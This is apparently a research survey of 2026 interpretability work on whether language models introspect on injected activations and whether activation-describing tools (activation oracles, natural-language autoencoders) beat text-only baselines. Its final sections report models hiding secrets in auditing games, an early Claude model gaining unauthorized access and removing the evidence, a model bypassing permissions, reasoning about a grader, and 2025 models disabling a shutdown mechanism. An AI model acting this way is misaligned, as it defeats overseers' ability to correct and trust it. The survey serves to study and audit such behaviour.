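For both questions, the logit difference rose with strength in a similar pattern and varied with the layer in much the same way. At a strength of about 6, the model answered "yes" to the question about thoughts and "no" to the one about arithmetic. Counting answers at that strength would have suggested introspection, although the shifts in logit difference were similar. Smaller Qwen and Llama models behaved the same way.

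A reader who repeated the test on two Gemma 2 models got mixed results. For some concepts, such as "sandwich", the answers to the two questions changed differently, while for others, such as "water", they changed together.

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct more systematically in *Detecting the Disturbance*, first released as *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*. They injected ten concepts at eight layers and five strengths and compared the detection question with factual questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" The table shows the average change in logit difference at some of the layers.

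| Injection layer | Detection question | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.65 | +1.66 |
| 4 | +0.49 | +0.50 |
| 8 | −0.13 | −0.12 |
| 20 | −0.41 | −0.40 |

Across all 40 combinations of layer and injection strength, the changes in logit difference on the introspection question and the factual questions had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by an average of 0.01. The strongest injections at layer 0 raised the logit difference by an average of 3.19 on the introspection question and 3.22 on the factual questions. The usual level on the introspection question was −3.96, so the model still tended to prefer "no". By one measure, the model detected these injections with 97.3 percent accuracy, but that measure counted an answer as "yes" if its logit difference rose above −3.96.

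These results refute the claim that the yes-or-no test shows introspection in this model. They only partly fit the idea of lost confidence, because injection at layer 8 and deeper made "no" slightly more likely, and a loss of confidence should have made it less likely. They fit better with a shift that is the same for every yes-or-no question and whose direction depends on the layer.

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports almost the same result for the same model but draws the opposite conclusion. It compares the detection question with "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" and also finds a correlation of 0.999. It treats this correlation and a mean "control net signal" of −0.006 as evidence against a general bias toward "yes". But such a bias would produce a near-perfect correlation. The paper defines the net signal as the log probability of "yes" minus that of "no", so a value near zero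 for the arithmetic question would mean that the model gave the two answers about equal probability. If the figure is instead the difference between the two questions, as in Hahami and colleagues' paper, it means that the detection question had no advantage over the arithmetic one.

### Fourteen models, mismatched concepts and inverted questions

An August 2026 study extended the comparison to 14 open-weight models from five families, using 50 concepts, seven layers and five strengths. It calculated an introspection score by subtracting the shift on factual questions from the shift on the detection question. The average score was 0.013 logits (95 percent confidence interval −0.138 to 0.163). Individual models had large scores in both directions, including +4.14 for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and −2.83 for one with 32 billion.

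The narrow published interval is a misleading guide to other models, presumably because it treats the many injections within each model as separate evidence. Given the four most extreme scores reported, an interval based on differences between models would extend at least about 1 logit either way. The study shows no consistent advantage for detection across these models, but it doesn't show that each model's advantage is close to zero.

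The score can also be large in a model that notices nothing. Suppose injection shrinks every logit difference by a fraction c. A question that starts at Δ then shifts by −cΔ, and the score is

−cΔ(detection) + cΔ(factual) = c(Δ(factual) − Δ(detection)).

The table gives an invented example with c = 0.5.

| Model | Detection question before | Factual question before | Detection shift | Factual shift | Score |
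|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | −4 | +5 | +2 | +3 |
| B | −4 | −10 | +2 | +5 | −3 |

The two models differ only in their initial confidence. The study found that questions with a strongly negative logit difference usually shifted furthest toward "yes".

A mismatch test checked whether the models' answers depended on the injected concept. The prompt asked about one named concept, while the researcher injected either that concept or a very different one. A model that recognized an injected "oceans" concept should have been more likely to answer "yes" when asked about oceans than when asked about masquerades. None of the 14 models showed a statistically significant difference. This is good evidence that their immediate answers did not depend on recognizing the concept. It is weaker evidence that they could not detect the injection at all, because a model that detected a disturbance without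 identifying its content would give the same result.

An inversion test then reversed the correct answers. The detection question became "Was this a control trial (no injection)?", and questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" became "Is the Earth round?" A general push toward "yes" should make the model more confident that the Earth is round, while a loss of confidence should move that answer toward "no". An introspective model should move further toward "no" on the inverted detection question than on the factual ones.

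The averages for individual models were mixed. On individual questions, large logit differences tended to shrink toward zero whether they favored "yes" or "no". Lost confidence therefore explains more in these experiments than a simple push toward "yes" does, though the mixed averages suggest that lost confidence isn't the only effect.

### Removing the injection before the question

In the August study, the vector was still active when the model answered. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept vector while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct processed the first message and a fixed reply, then removed it before asking whether the model detected a thought. The model could still use what it had stored from the earlier text, but the vector no longer acted directly on its answer.

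With a plain prompt, injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. The researchers then added a document that explained how a language model might access its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, injection raised the probability from 0.8 to 39.9 percent.

The controls included 16 questions with an obvious "no" answer, 8 with an obvious "yes", 6 matters of opinion and 4 confusing questions that the model answered unreliably, such as "Do snakes have eyelids?" The probability of "yes" shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points on the obvious questions, by up to 8.0 on matters of opinion and by up to 25.8 on the confusing questions. In several conditions, it shifted more on the confusing questions than on the question about introspection.

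The small shifts on obvious questions are less informative than they seem. A rise from 0.8 to 39.9 percent is about 4.4 logits. On a question whose answer is obviously "no", the same shift would raise the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points if it started below about 0.0025 percent, which is plausible for a question about breathing underwater. The confusing questions are a better test, and on those the injection clearly affected answers unrelated to introspection.

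The document's effect is harder to explain as a fixed push toward "yes". A shift of 4.4 logits from the plain prompt's 0.2 percent would give about 14 percent, not 0.3 percent. The document's length doesn't explain the difference either, because filler text of the same length had only a minor effect with this prompt. Something about the document changed how the injection affected the answer. It may have helped the model use information about its earlier states, or weakened the model's tendency to answer "no".

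Other prompts gave confusing results. With a vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", meaningless filler text gave the best accuracy, 84 percent. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 75.2 to 37.9 percent when the researchers added the document about introspection.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked the model to choose the injected concept from a shuffled, numbered list of nine. In the best condition, the choices read from a late layer carried 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the concept. These choices were almost always correct for "programming" but never for "cats" or "bread". Random noise cannot explain the results, because the choices depend on the concept. However, a "programming" vector can make the matching item more prominent without the model recognizing that its activations were changed. The researchers acknowledge this limit and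 do not claim to have shown that the model represents its own states as such.

### Detecting a disturbance but not its content

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment on two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts. At the best layers, counting only coherent replies, Qwen claimed to detect 53.9 percent of injections and Llama 31.7 percent. Qwen named the right concept at most 13.9 percent of the time and Llama at most 12.9 percent. Neither model falsely claimed to detect an injection, in 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

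The models' wrong guesses were often unrelated to the injected concept. Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple" 74.8 percent of the time. Wrong guesses also came earlier, after about 12 words, while correct ones came after about 15 to 43, depending on the layer. Ending the injection before the reply barely changed how often Qwen claimed to detect a thought, but at later layers it made Qwen mention the concept much less often.

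Lederman and Mahowald concluded that these models can detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. On this account, the models name the correct concept mostly because the vector is still affecting their reply. This would also explain why the mismatch test showed no difference between the right and wrong concept.

An obvious factual question differs from the detection question in more than its answer, so the study added stricter controls. One prompt kept the explanation about injected thoughts but asked whether another model had received one. At many layers, Qwen answered "yes" about as often as when asked about itself. This suggests that injection made it more likely to affirm claims about injected thoughts in general.

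Lederman and Mahowald then focused on layers and strengths where the two rates differed. With one of these settings, Qwen still claimed in 29 percent of trials to feel as though it had hands. In 16.3 percent of coherent replies, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate for thoughts injected into Qwen itself. This is some evidence that the model responds specifically to its own state, although choosing settings where the rates differed favors that result.

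Comparing the model's scores for "yes" and "no" is more convincing because it avoids the problem with answer rates. The researchers applied the model's final output step to activations in middle layers, a method called the logit lens. Even in replies where the model denied detecting anything, injection often raised the ratio of "yes" to "no" to 10 to 1,000 times its level without injection. On obvious factual questions, injection substantially lowered the ratio. Neither a uniform push toward "yes" nor a simple loss of confidence can explain changes in opposite directions. But the factual questions were very different from the prompts about hands and cows, so this does not rule out a bias toward accepting strange claims about experience.

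### A circuit that holds back "no"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, looked for the components behind these answers, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They first asked whether detected vectors simply point toward "yes". They split 500 concepts into those the model often detected and those it rarely detected, and found the direction separating the two groups' averages.

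Replacing an often-detected vector's component along this direction with that of a rarely detected vector lowered the detection rate from 66.1 to 39.0 percent. Replacing everything except that component lowered the rate to 44.4 percent, so detection depends on more than one direction.

Opposite vectors gave further evidence. If d is the direction that promotes "yes" and a and b are the vectors for two concepts, then

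d · (a − b) = −d · (b − a).

A purely linear push toward "yes" could come from a − b or from b − a, but not both. The model detected both directions in 23.3 percent of pairs of often-detected concepts, which is evidence against a single linear push. Lost confidence could still explain the result, because a disturbance could reduce confidence whichever way it points.

The circuit somewhat resembles that rival explanation. Certain late-layer features, which the researchers call gates, promote "no" when there is no injection. Many kinds of injection activate earlier features that suppress the gates. When the team restored the gates' usual activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. This is good evidence that the gates affect the answer, but to call this a circuit for introspection, we would also need to know that suppressing the gates doesn't weaken "no" on unrelated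 questions.

The ability to detect injected thoughts appeared only after some kinds of training. The base model claimed to detect a thought about 40 percent of the time, with or without an injection. Across the released training stages of OLMo-3.1-32B, false claims fell to almost zero only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Zero false positives therefore reflect a learned reluctance to claim injected thoughts, but "yes" answers were still more common when a thought had been injected.

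Removing a direction linked to refusals raised detection in Gemma from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false claims rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. Macar and colleagues concluded that models have more introspective ability than they normally show. But that increase in detection is a shift of about 2.7 logits, which would also raise a false-claim rate of 0.5 percent to roughly 7.3 percent. Removing the direction may therefore have made the model more willing to say "yes" without helping it distinguish the two kinds of trial.

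### Locating the injection

Some experiments avoid "yes" and "no" answers. In *Introspection via localization* (2025), Godet showed a model five sentences, injected a vector into one and asked which sentence contained the injected thought. The injection targeted each sentence in turn, so a model that always gave the same number would score 20 percent. Models with about 1 billion parameters or more beat chance, and larger models generally scored higher. Gemma 3 27B reached 98 percent at its best layer, in 50 predictions. Godet reported having been skeptical and changing position considerably because of the result.

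Hahami and colleagues found the same in the Llama model that had failed their yes-or-no test. Its accuracy reached 88 percent in identifying which of ten sentences contained the injection. It reached 83 percent in identifying the stronger of two injections, where chance is 50 percent. Both abilities disappeared when the injection came in later layers.

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) let models name one of ten positions or answer "none". Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters named the right position 44 to 66 percent of the time on average. With random vectors of equal size, accuracy was below the 10 percent expected from guessing. These averages come from concepts selected for high accuracy in earlier trials, so accuracy would probably be lower for other concepts. The Llama model also often named a position when nothing had changed.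 When the labels were numbers in shuffled order, it correctly answered "none" in only 13 percent of such trials.

Neither a general push toward "yes" nor a general loss of confidence can explain how the models pick the right sentence, so these results show that even small models can use information about where an injection happened. But the results don't show that the models can tell a change in their activations from a sentence that merely looks odd.

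Readers of Godet's post tested this by altering the text of one sentence instead of its activations. The table shows how often two models named the altered sentence as the one with the injected thought. In the last row, the prompt only asked for a sentence and did not mention introspection.

| Change to one of the five sentences | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Injected vector | 90.2% | 89.8% |
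| Typos | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Capital letters | 92.2% | 84.6% |
| Translation into French | 87.2% | 87.0% |
| Injected vector, no question about thoughts | 28.2% | 12.0% |

The last row shows that injection doesn't make a model choose the sentence regardless of the question. The other rows show that a typo works at least as well as an injection. When one sentence had typos and another had an injected vector, the model chose the typos 93.8 percent of the time. A warning that one sentence might be a decoy lowered this only to 92.5 percent.

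Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, made a similar comparison with the detection question. In Lindsey's design, only injection trials have an unusual internal state, so a model could succeed by detecting anything unusual. Singh and colleagues added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model toward a concept. Four open-weight models often classified these as injections, even when told to distinguish prompting from injection.

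Whether this refutes introspection depends on the definition. Singh and colleagues require a model to represent its own internal states, not merely react to them. They argue that a model could pass their new test without meeting that condition. Zou and colleagues count the detection of an internal change as introspective if the model's report depends on that change and does not simply translate it into an answer. The results are consistent with the models detecting something unusual, but give little reason to think that they know what kind of change it was.

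### What survives in small and large models

The yes-or-no results are not evidence of introspection in the small models that Godet and Hahami and colleagues tested, because answers to unrelated questions shifted just as much. The claim that such models can locate a disturbance still holds, but the typo results weaken the further claim that they recognize the disturbance as a change to their own activations.

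In larger open models, a general shift toward "yes" explains less of the apparent introspection. Lederman and Mahowald found that scores on detection and factual questions moved in opposite directions, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found effects after removing the vector. There is moderate evidence that some of these models detect disturbances, though the results depend heavily on the prompt and layer. The evidence that they recognize the injected concept is weaker.

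The claim about Claude remains unresolved. Lindsey's unrelated questions make a large general bias less likely, but the published comparison uses answer rates rather than logit differences. Researchers outside Anthropic can't measure those differences because they can't inject vectors into Claude's activations. Results from other models can't resolve the claim either, because even the open models differ so much from one another.

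### Can models control their own activations?

Lindsey also tested whether models can change their internal states on request. The prompt told Claude to write a given sentence and either to think or not to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", while writing it. Lindsey then measured how closely Claude's activations during the sentence matched the vector for that word.

All the models showed a stronger match when told to think about the word than when told not to. Offering a reward for thinking about it had a similar effect. Positive and negative statements that only mentioned the word, such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums", differed much less or not at all. The instruction therefore affected the activations beyond the effect of the word appearing in the prompt.

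A model can follow an instruction to think about aquariums without monitoring its activations. The instruction may prepare it to write about aquariums, even if it then writes something else. Lindsey notes that this kind of control may not require introspective awareness. In Opus 4.1, the match between the activations and the word disappeared by the last layer, so the word seems to have had little effect on the output.

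Ji-An and colleagues had made a broader claim in 2025, that models can monitor and control their internal activations. Their experiment was modeled on neurofeedback, in which people see a measure of their brain activity and learn to change it. They trained a probe on a model's activations, for example to separate morally good from bad actions. They then showed the model sentences labeled with the probe's output and asked it to predict labels for new sentences or to imitate one of the labels. The models did both with some success.

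Singh and colleagues found that the prediction task didn't require access to activations. In one version, the labels came from the main directions along which the activations varied. Classifiers that used only each sentence's initial word vectors, before the model had processed any context, predicted these labels about as well as the model did, or better. In another version, they shuffled the moral labels before training the probe, so its output no longer matched the sentences' meaning. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label. Part of this drop may have occurred because an arbitrary direction is harder to learn from examples, but the model's original success clearly depended on meaning that anyone could read in the text.

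The control task has the same problem. If the examples with label 1 describe helping people, the model can write another sentence about helping people. The probe's output then rises because the new text changes the activations. In *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) call this the trivial mechanism. Ji-An and colleagues also ran a version that replaced the model's output with a fixed sentence, but Aoki and colleagues object that the model may still have been planning a sentence that matched the examples.

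Their own experiment removed both clues. They told the model to repeat the same sentence on every turn and to maximize a score, but did not explain the score or give labeled examples. The score came from a probe for sentiment, moral acceptability or truth. It rose with the probe's output in one condition and fell with it in another. A model that controlled its activations should have moved the probe's output in opposite directions in the two conditions over the 50 turns.

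Aoki and colleagues ran 120 tests across four models, three datasets, five layers and two measures, one based on the probe and the other on the model's own judgment of the sentence. In 45 of them, the effect was statistically significant and in the expected direction, but every effect was small. For sentiment in the middle layer, both measures rose over time in all conditions, including one with random scores.

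Chance alone is unlikely to explain 45 significant results, even though many of the tests used the same sessions. The scores might explain some of them, because a high score can resemble praise and make the conversation more positive. If most sentences started with a probe output above 50 percent, the condition that rewarded positive sentiment would also have given higher scores. Sentiment accounted for 24 of the 45 results, so matching the scores between conditions would help separate control of the activations from an ordinary response to praise.

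## Tools that describe activations tested against reading the text

Some interpretability tools use one language model to describe another model's activations, or answer questions about them, in plain English. Developers present these tools as a way to learn what a model is thinking. When researchers compared these tools with a reader that had only the text, the activations usually added little or nothing. The tools have done better on models trained to hide something.

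### Activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders

An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the target model, the one under study. To ask about a film review, they run the target model on the review and record its activations at a few tokens. They then give the oracle a prompt with one placeholder token for each recorded activation, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, they add the recorded vector v to the oracle's own activation h:

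h′ = h + |h| · v/|v|.

The scaling makes the added vector as long as h, whichever layer it came from. The oracle receives no other information about the review.

Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples to train their oracles to answer questions about a system prompt, answer yes-or-no questions about a text, and predict the words just before or after the recorded tokens.

A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) needs neither questions nor labeled answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the target model together. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a short description z, and the reconstructor turns z back into a vector R(z). The verbalizer's reward is

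r = −|h − R(z)|²,

so a description scores well if the reconstructor can recover the activation from it. The reward doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. To keep it in English, the researchers first train both copies on summaries that Claude wrote of the text before each activation, and then penalize the verbalizer for drifting far from that style. The finished autoencoders recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations.

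### "Turning Claude's thoughts into text"

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) announced a method for describing a model's activations in text. According to the announcement, the descriptions show that Claude recognized a test on 26 percent of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 percent of real conversations.

The technical paper supports its claims with case studies. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the responses had not. In another case, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a problem whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without comment. The descriptions suggested it had worked out the answer before calling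 the tool, and a separate method that traces the influence of features supported this.

The descriptions also contained many false details about the text, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading them for recurring themes. They concede that a language model given the full text would probably score well on all five of their quantitative tests. Those tests can compare autoencoders, but they can't show that activations provide any information beyond what's in the text.

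### Answering from the text alone

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, made this comparison for two older methods. Latent interpretation tuning (LIT), the forerunner of activation oracles, inserts the activations for a whole text into a fine-tuned model. Patchscopes inserts a single activation into a model with no special training. Each task was to state a fact about something named in the text, such as the currency of the United States. The "privileged information" in the title is information that someone could get from the activations but not by prompting the model.

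They ran two text-only controls. In the first, an ordinary copy of the model received the original text and the question. In the second, they trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the layer 15 activations, then gave the reconstruction to the ordinary copy. The table shows accuracy in percent for Llama 3.1 8B, which served as both the target and the model that answered.

| Task | LIT, with activations | Original text only | Reconstructed text only |
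|---|---|---|---|
| Country to currency | 79 | 82 | 82 |
| Food to country | 45 | 58 | 59 |
| Athlete to position | 66 | 59 | 58 |
| Athlete to sport | 84 | 76 | 76 |
| Product to company | 67 | 67 | 68 |
| Star to constellation | 41 | 43 | 42 |
| Average | 64 | 64 | 64 |

LIT did better than reading the original text on the two athlete tasks and worse on foods, but their averages were the same. With a Ministral model, LIT averaged 61 percent and reading the original text averaged 68 percent. Patchscopes averaged 38 percent on Llama and 27 percent on Ministral, even though it got credit if any of many outputs contained the answer.

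The second control shows that the activations contain enough information for LIT to work out the text's content and then answer from general knowledge, but not that LIT does this. A tool that read the target's knowledge would get similar scores, because both copies of the model know the same currencies. These tasks therefore can't determine whether LIT reads the target's knowledge or uses its own.

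To test whether the verbalizer's answers came from the activations or from the text, Li and colleagues fine-tuned target models on biographies of fictional people, which gave each target information the verbalizer lacked. The text then gave only a person's name. LIT identified the person's country of origin 72 percent of the time when the countries fit the names, but only 3 percent of the time after the researchers shuffled the countries among the people. With invented names and attributes, both LIT and Patchscopes scored zero on all six questions. When the verbalizer was given activations from the target trained on shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones, which suggests that it inferred them from the names.

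They also reversed the setup, training the verbalizer but not the target on the invented facts. LIT then gave answers matching those facts 12 to 45 percent of the time, although the target had never learned them. Some of this may be luck, because each attribute had at most ten possible values, but the higher scores suggest the verbalizer was using its own knowledge.

Activation oracles did somewhat better on a new version of the shuffled test. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, accuracy with open-weight models rose from about 5 percent without oracle training to about 14 percent with it, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent. Many of the answers applied to only three to five of the 100 people, so guessing would rarely do as well. This is evidence that oracles can extract some information that isn't in the text. The low scores may be partly due to the target models, which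 answered over 80 percent of open-ended questions correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions.

Li and colleagues conclude that a fair test needs information that only the target learned in training, for example through fine-tuning or a later training cutoff. They also suggest using inputs on which the target and the verbalizer normally give different answers. If the verbalizer changes its answer when it receives the target's activations, it may be using them.

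### Predicting what a prompt edit will do

People who audit models often want to know why a model did something, which is harder than recovering a fact. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested newer tools on this question. They reasoned that a good explanation of a behavior should help someone predict whether a given change to the prompt would alter it. Their automated procedure, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), has four steps:

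1. The target model answers each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviors that occur at least 30 percent of the time.
3. An Opus agent makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt for each behavior. After each edit, the target gives 30 new responses, and another model counts how often the behavior occurs.
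4. A judge model checks whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a program containing a function called randomNum, with parameters named "max" and "min". Gemma wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it actually returns 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", so the original names had evidently misled it.

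Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims that a specific edit changes how often a behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They labeled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out those in between. The false claims were still plausible, because the agent had thought those edits worth testing.

A predictor model then read a transcript and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It had no other information in the transcript-only baseline, but in the other conditions it could make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE with labeled features. It could not edit the prompt or the activations, since that would come close to running the experiment. The table shows AUROCs on 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B.

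| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved on the transcript alone for any of the three predictors, and the NLA and SAE made Gemini's predictions much worse. The tools didn't help with a second target, Qwen3-8B, either. With Opus as the predictor, the researchers also varied the number of calls and token positions. At every setting, the AUROC with a tool was between 0.012 lower and 0.004 higher than with the transcript alone, and no difference was clearly distinguishable from zero. Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimizing the prompts and settings for each tool, also without success.

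The baseline was well short of perfect, so there was probably room for improvement. It is unclear how much, because some of the edits may be impossible to predict without running them.

### Descriptions without the causal link

The tools' descriptions usually included both the behavior and the part of the prompt that mattered, but the predictor already had both in the transcript and needed the connection between them. Among 479 claims in which the edit changed the behavior, a judge model found an explicit causal statement in the NLA's output for only three, or 0.6 percent. Searching the descriptions of every token, rather than only the tokens the predictor had chosen, raised this to 1.2 percent.

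Weaker hints appeared for 47 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones. Alone, they predicted which claims were true with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the transcript on the same claims. Adding them to the transcript improved the AUROC by 0.001, so they seem to have mostly repeated information already in the transcript.

The tools did affect the predictor's answers. With the NLA, Opus changed its answer on 16 percent of true claims and 10 percent of false ones, usually to "no effect". Its accuracy rose from 74 to 81 percent on false claims and fell from 73 to 63 percent on true ones.

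In one example of a gain from earlier runs, a user asked for a small model to build a chatbot, and Gemma recommended MiniLM, which can't generate text. The predictor estimated the probability that Gemma would change its recommendation if told that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The NLA's descriptions didn't mention MiniLM's limitation, so the predictor correctly lowered its probability from 0.50 to 0.25.

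In the other example, Gemma looked up a streaming channel called "xqc" that the user hadn't mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and replacing that default stopped the behavior. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the descriptions were about giving examples of famous streamers. The predictor wrongly lowered its probability from 0.56 to 0.32.

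Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend NLAs mainly for generating hypotheses, a use CHIVE doesn't test. Karvonen and colleagues therefore ran a separate text-only check on four of the published case studies, including the Russian answers and the rigged tool. They described each behavior, but not its cause, to two older Claude models whose training data predated the NLA paper, and asked each model for five hypotheses, ten times. In every case, the published cause was among the first three hypotheses at least six times out of ten.

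This weakens the claim that thinking of these causes required the NLA. It is weaker evidence about what auditors would have thought of at the time, because the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers and may have included the most relevant details. A list of five causes that includes the right one also doesn't show which one is right.

### Models trained to hide something

The same kinds of tools have helped in auditing games, where researchers train a model to keep a secret and an auditor tries to find it. In one game, the model gives hints about a secret word but never states it. Karvonen and colleagues' activation oracle found the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. On a task with a hidden instruction, the oracle scored 59 percent and the earlier method 52 percent. Methods that only prompt the model remained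 competitive, and the best of them beat the oracle on one of the three secret-keeping tasks.

Anthropic reports a similar result for a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Auditors with an NLA identified the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts, compared with less than 3 percent for auditors with other tools. None of the auditors had access to the training data that created the motive.

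A secret of this kind is easier to find in activations because it is out of place there. If descriptions of a conversation about the weather keep mentioning gold, but the word isn't in the text, "gold" is a good guess for the secret. In CHIVE, the cause was an ordinary part of the prompt, so nothing in the activations stood out. The negative result therefore counts against assuming that the tools will work as well on behaviors nobody planted, but it doesn't overturn the results from auditing games.

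The benefit may also depend on which model reads the text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether Qwen3-8B could identify the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of 32 question wordings, Qwen was more accurate when given NLA descriptions of its own activations than when given the documents. The descriptions seem to have contained information that was in Qwen's activations but missing from its direct answers. Opus 4.8, however, was much more accurate from the documents alone.

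CHIVE's predictors were also far more capable than its main targets, which makes the transcript-only baseline hard to beat. A developer auditing its strongest model has no more capable model to use as a predictor, and neither study shows how much the tools would add then.

### What reconstruction rewards

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, trace the weakness of NLA explanations to the training reward, which depends on a description z only through the vector R(z). Two descriptions that produce the same vector therefore earn the same reward, even if one is true and the other false.

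One example is a description with two parts: that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first part is enough to recover the activation, replacing the second with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, may not lower the score. A description can therefore identify an activation correctly and still be wrong about what the activation does.

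One objection is that editing a description can change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description of Claude planning to rhyme with "rabbit", replaced "rabbit" and related words with "mouse" and words to match, and steered Claude with the difference between the vectors reconstructed from the two descriptions. Claude then replaced "rabbit" about half the time, usually with "mouse" or "house". In another test, changing "reward" to "penalty" made Claude more likely to choose odd numbers over the rewarded even ones, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. Šekrst and Geld reply that such edits show that the words pick out a state that affects the output, but don't settle whether that state is a plan or a belief, as the description implies.

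Other results suggest that reconstruction is a poor guide to whether a description is true. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, reconstruction worsened more when the claim was true than when it was false. It also worsened more when a false claim was related to the text than when it was unrelated, so closeness to the topic helped somewhat even when the claim was false. Both effects were noisy, and all the claims were about the text rather than the model's reasoning. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

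Bazzani and Mossing found that after the first 100 training steps, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period or a plausible method for solving a math problem. Neither longer training nor a better design improved results on a test of whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt, which would also explain the CHIVE result.

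A different reward might reduce invented details. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, note that two different sets of possible activations can have the same average and the same best reconstruction reward. They reward descriptions that distinguish such sets. In three model families, this limited the growth of unsupported claims while keeping the gains in usefulness from ordinary training.

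### Claims in system cards

Developers already use these tools in system cards, the reports they publish about new models. When an early version of Claude Mythos Preview gained access it shouldn't have had, then removed the evidence, NLA descriptions characterized the cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection. During Opus 4.8's training, the descriptions pointed to reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor the output mentioned.

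In a blog post about CHIVE, Karvonen and colleagues discuss how far their result applies to developers' use of interpretability tools. Most of the behaviors in CHIVE were simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. More sophisticated behavior, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer internal representations. Anyone who can sample from the target model can check CHIVE's answers directly, but developers turn to interpretability tools when they have no such check. Analyses in system cards also often concern what a model believed rather than what would have changed its behavior.

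Claims about what a model believes are hard to verify. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that NLA signs of evaluation awareness became rarer when they made test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would change in the same way. Rewritten prompts exposed this problem in probes for evaluation awareness. Descriptions of a completed action are also weak evidence of intent, because a model may represent an act as deceptive afterward without having intended to deceive.

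Many claims about what a model believes also imply a prediction about what it would do. According to one system card, a model saw its bypassing of permissions as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them had it seen doing so as illegitimate, and their tools failed to support causal claims of this kind. They advise treating such claims as suggestive and testing them where possible by changing the prompt or the activations. They also note that most case studies in system cards lack a comparison with someone who reads only the transcript, and recommend separating what the transcript shows from what only the tool revealed.

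Šekrst and Geld propose a similar separation within each description. They would identify the state in one field and describe what it does in another, marking the second field as a hypothesis until an intervention has tested it. They would also publish the tool's error rate on claims that readers can check against the text, as a minimum estimate of its error rate on claims about the model's reasoning.

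## Shutdown resistance tested with clearer instructions

In 2025, some language models disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of math problems. The proposed cause was a drive for self-preservation, which is a motive rather than a direction, feature, circuit or internal state like those in the earlier claims. Most of the evidence for it comes from behavior. In a follow-up test, the resistance disappeared when the prompt clearly gave shutdown priority.

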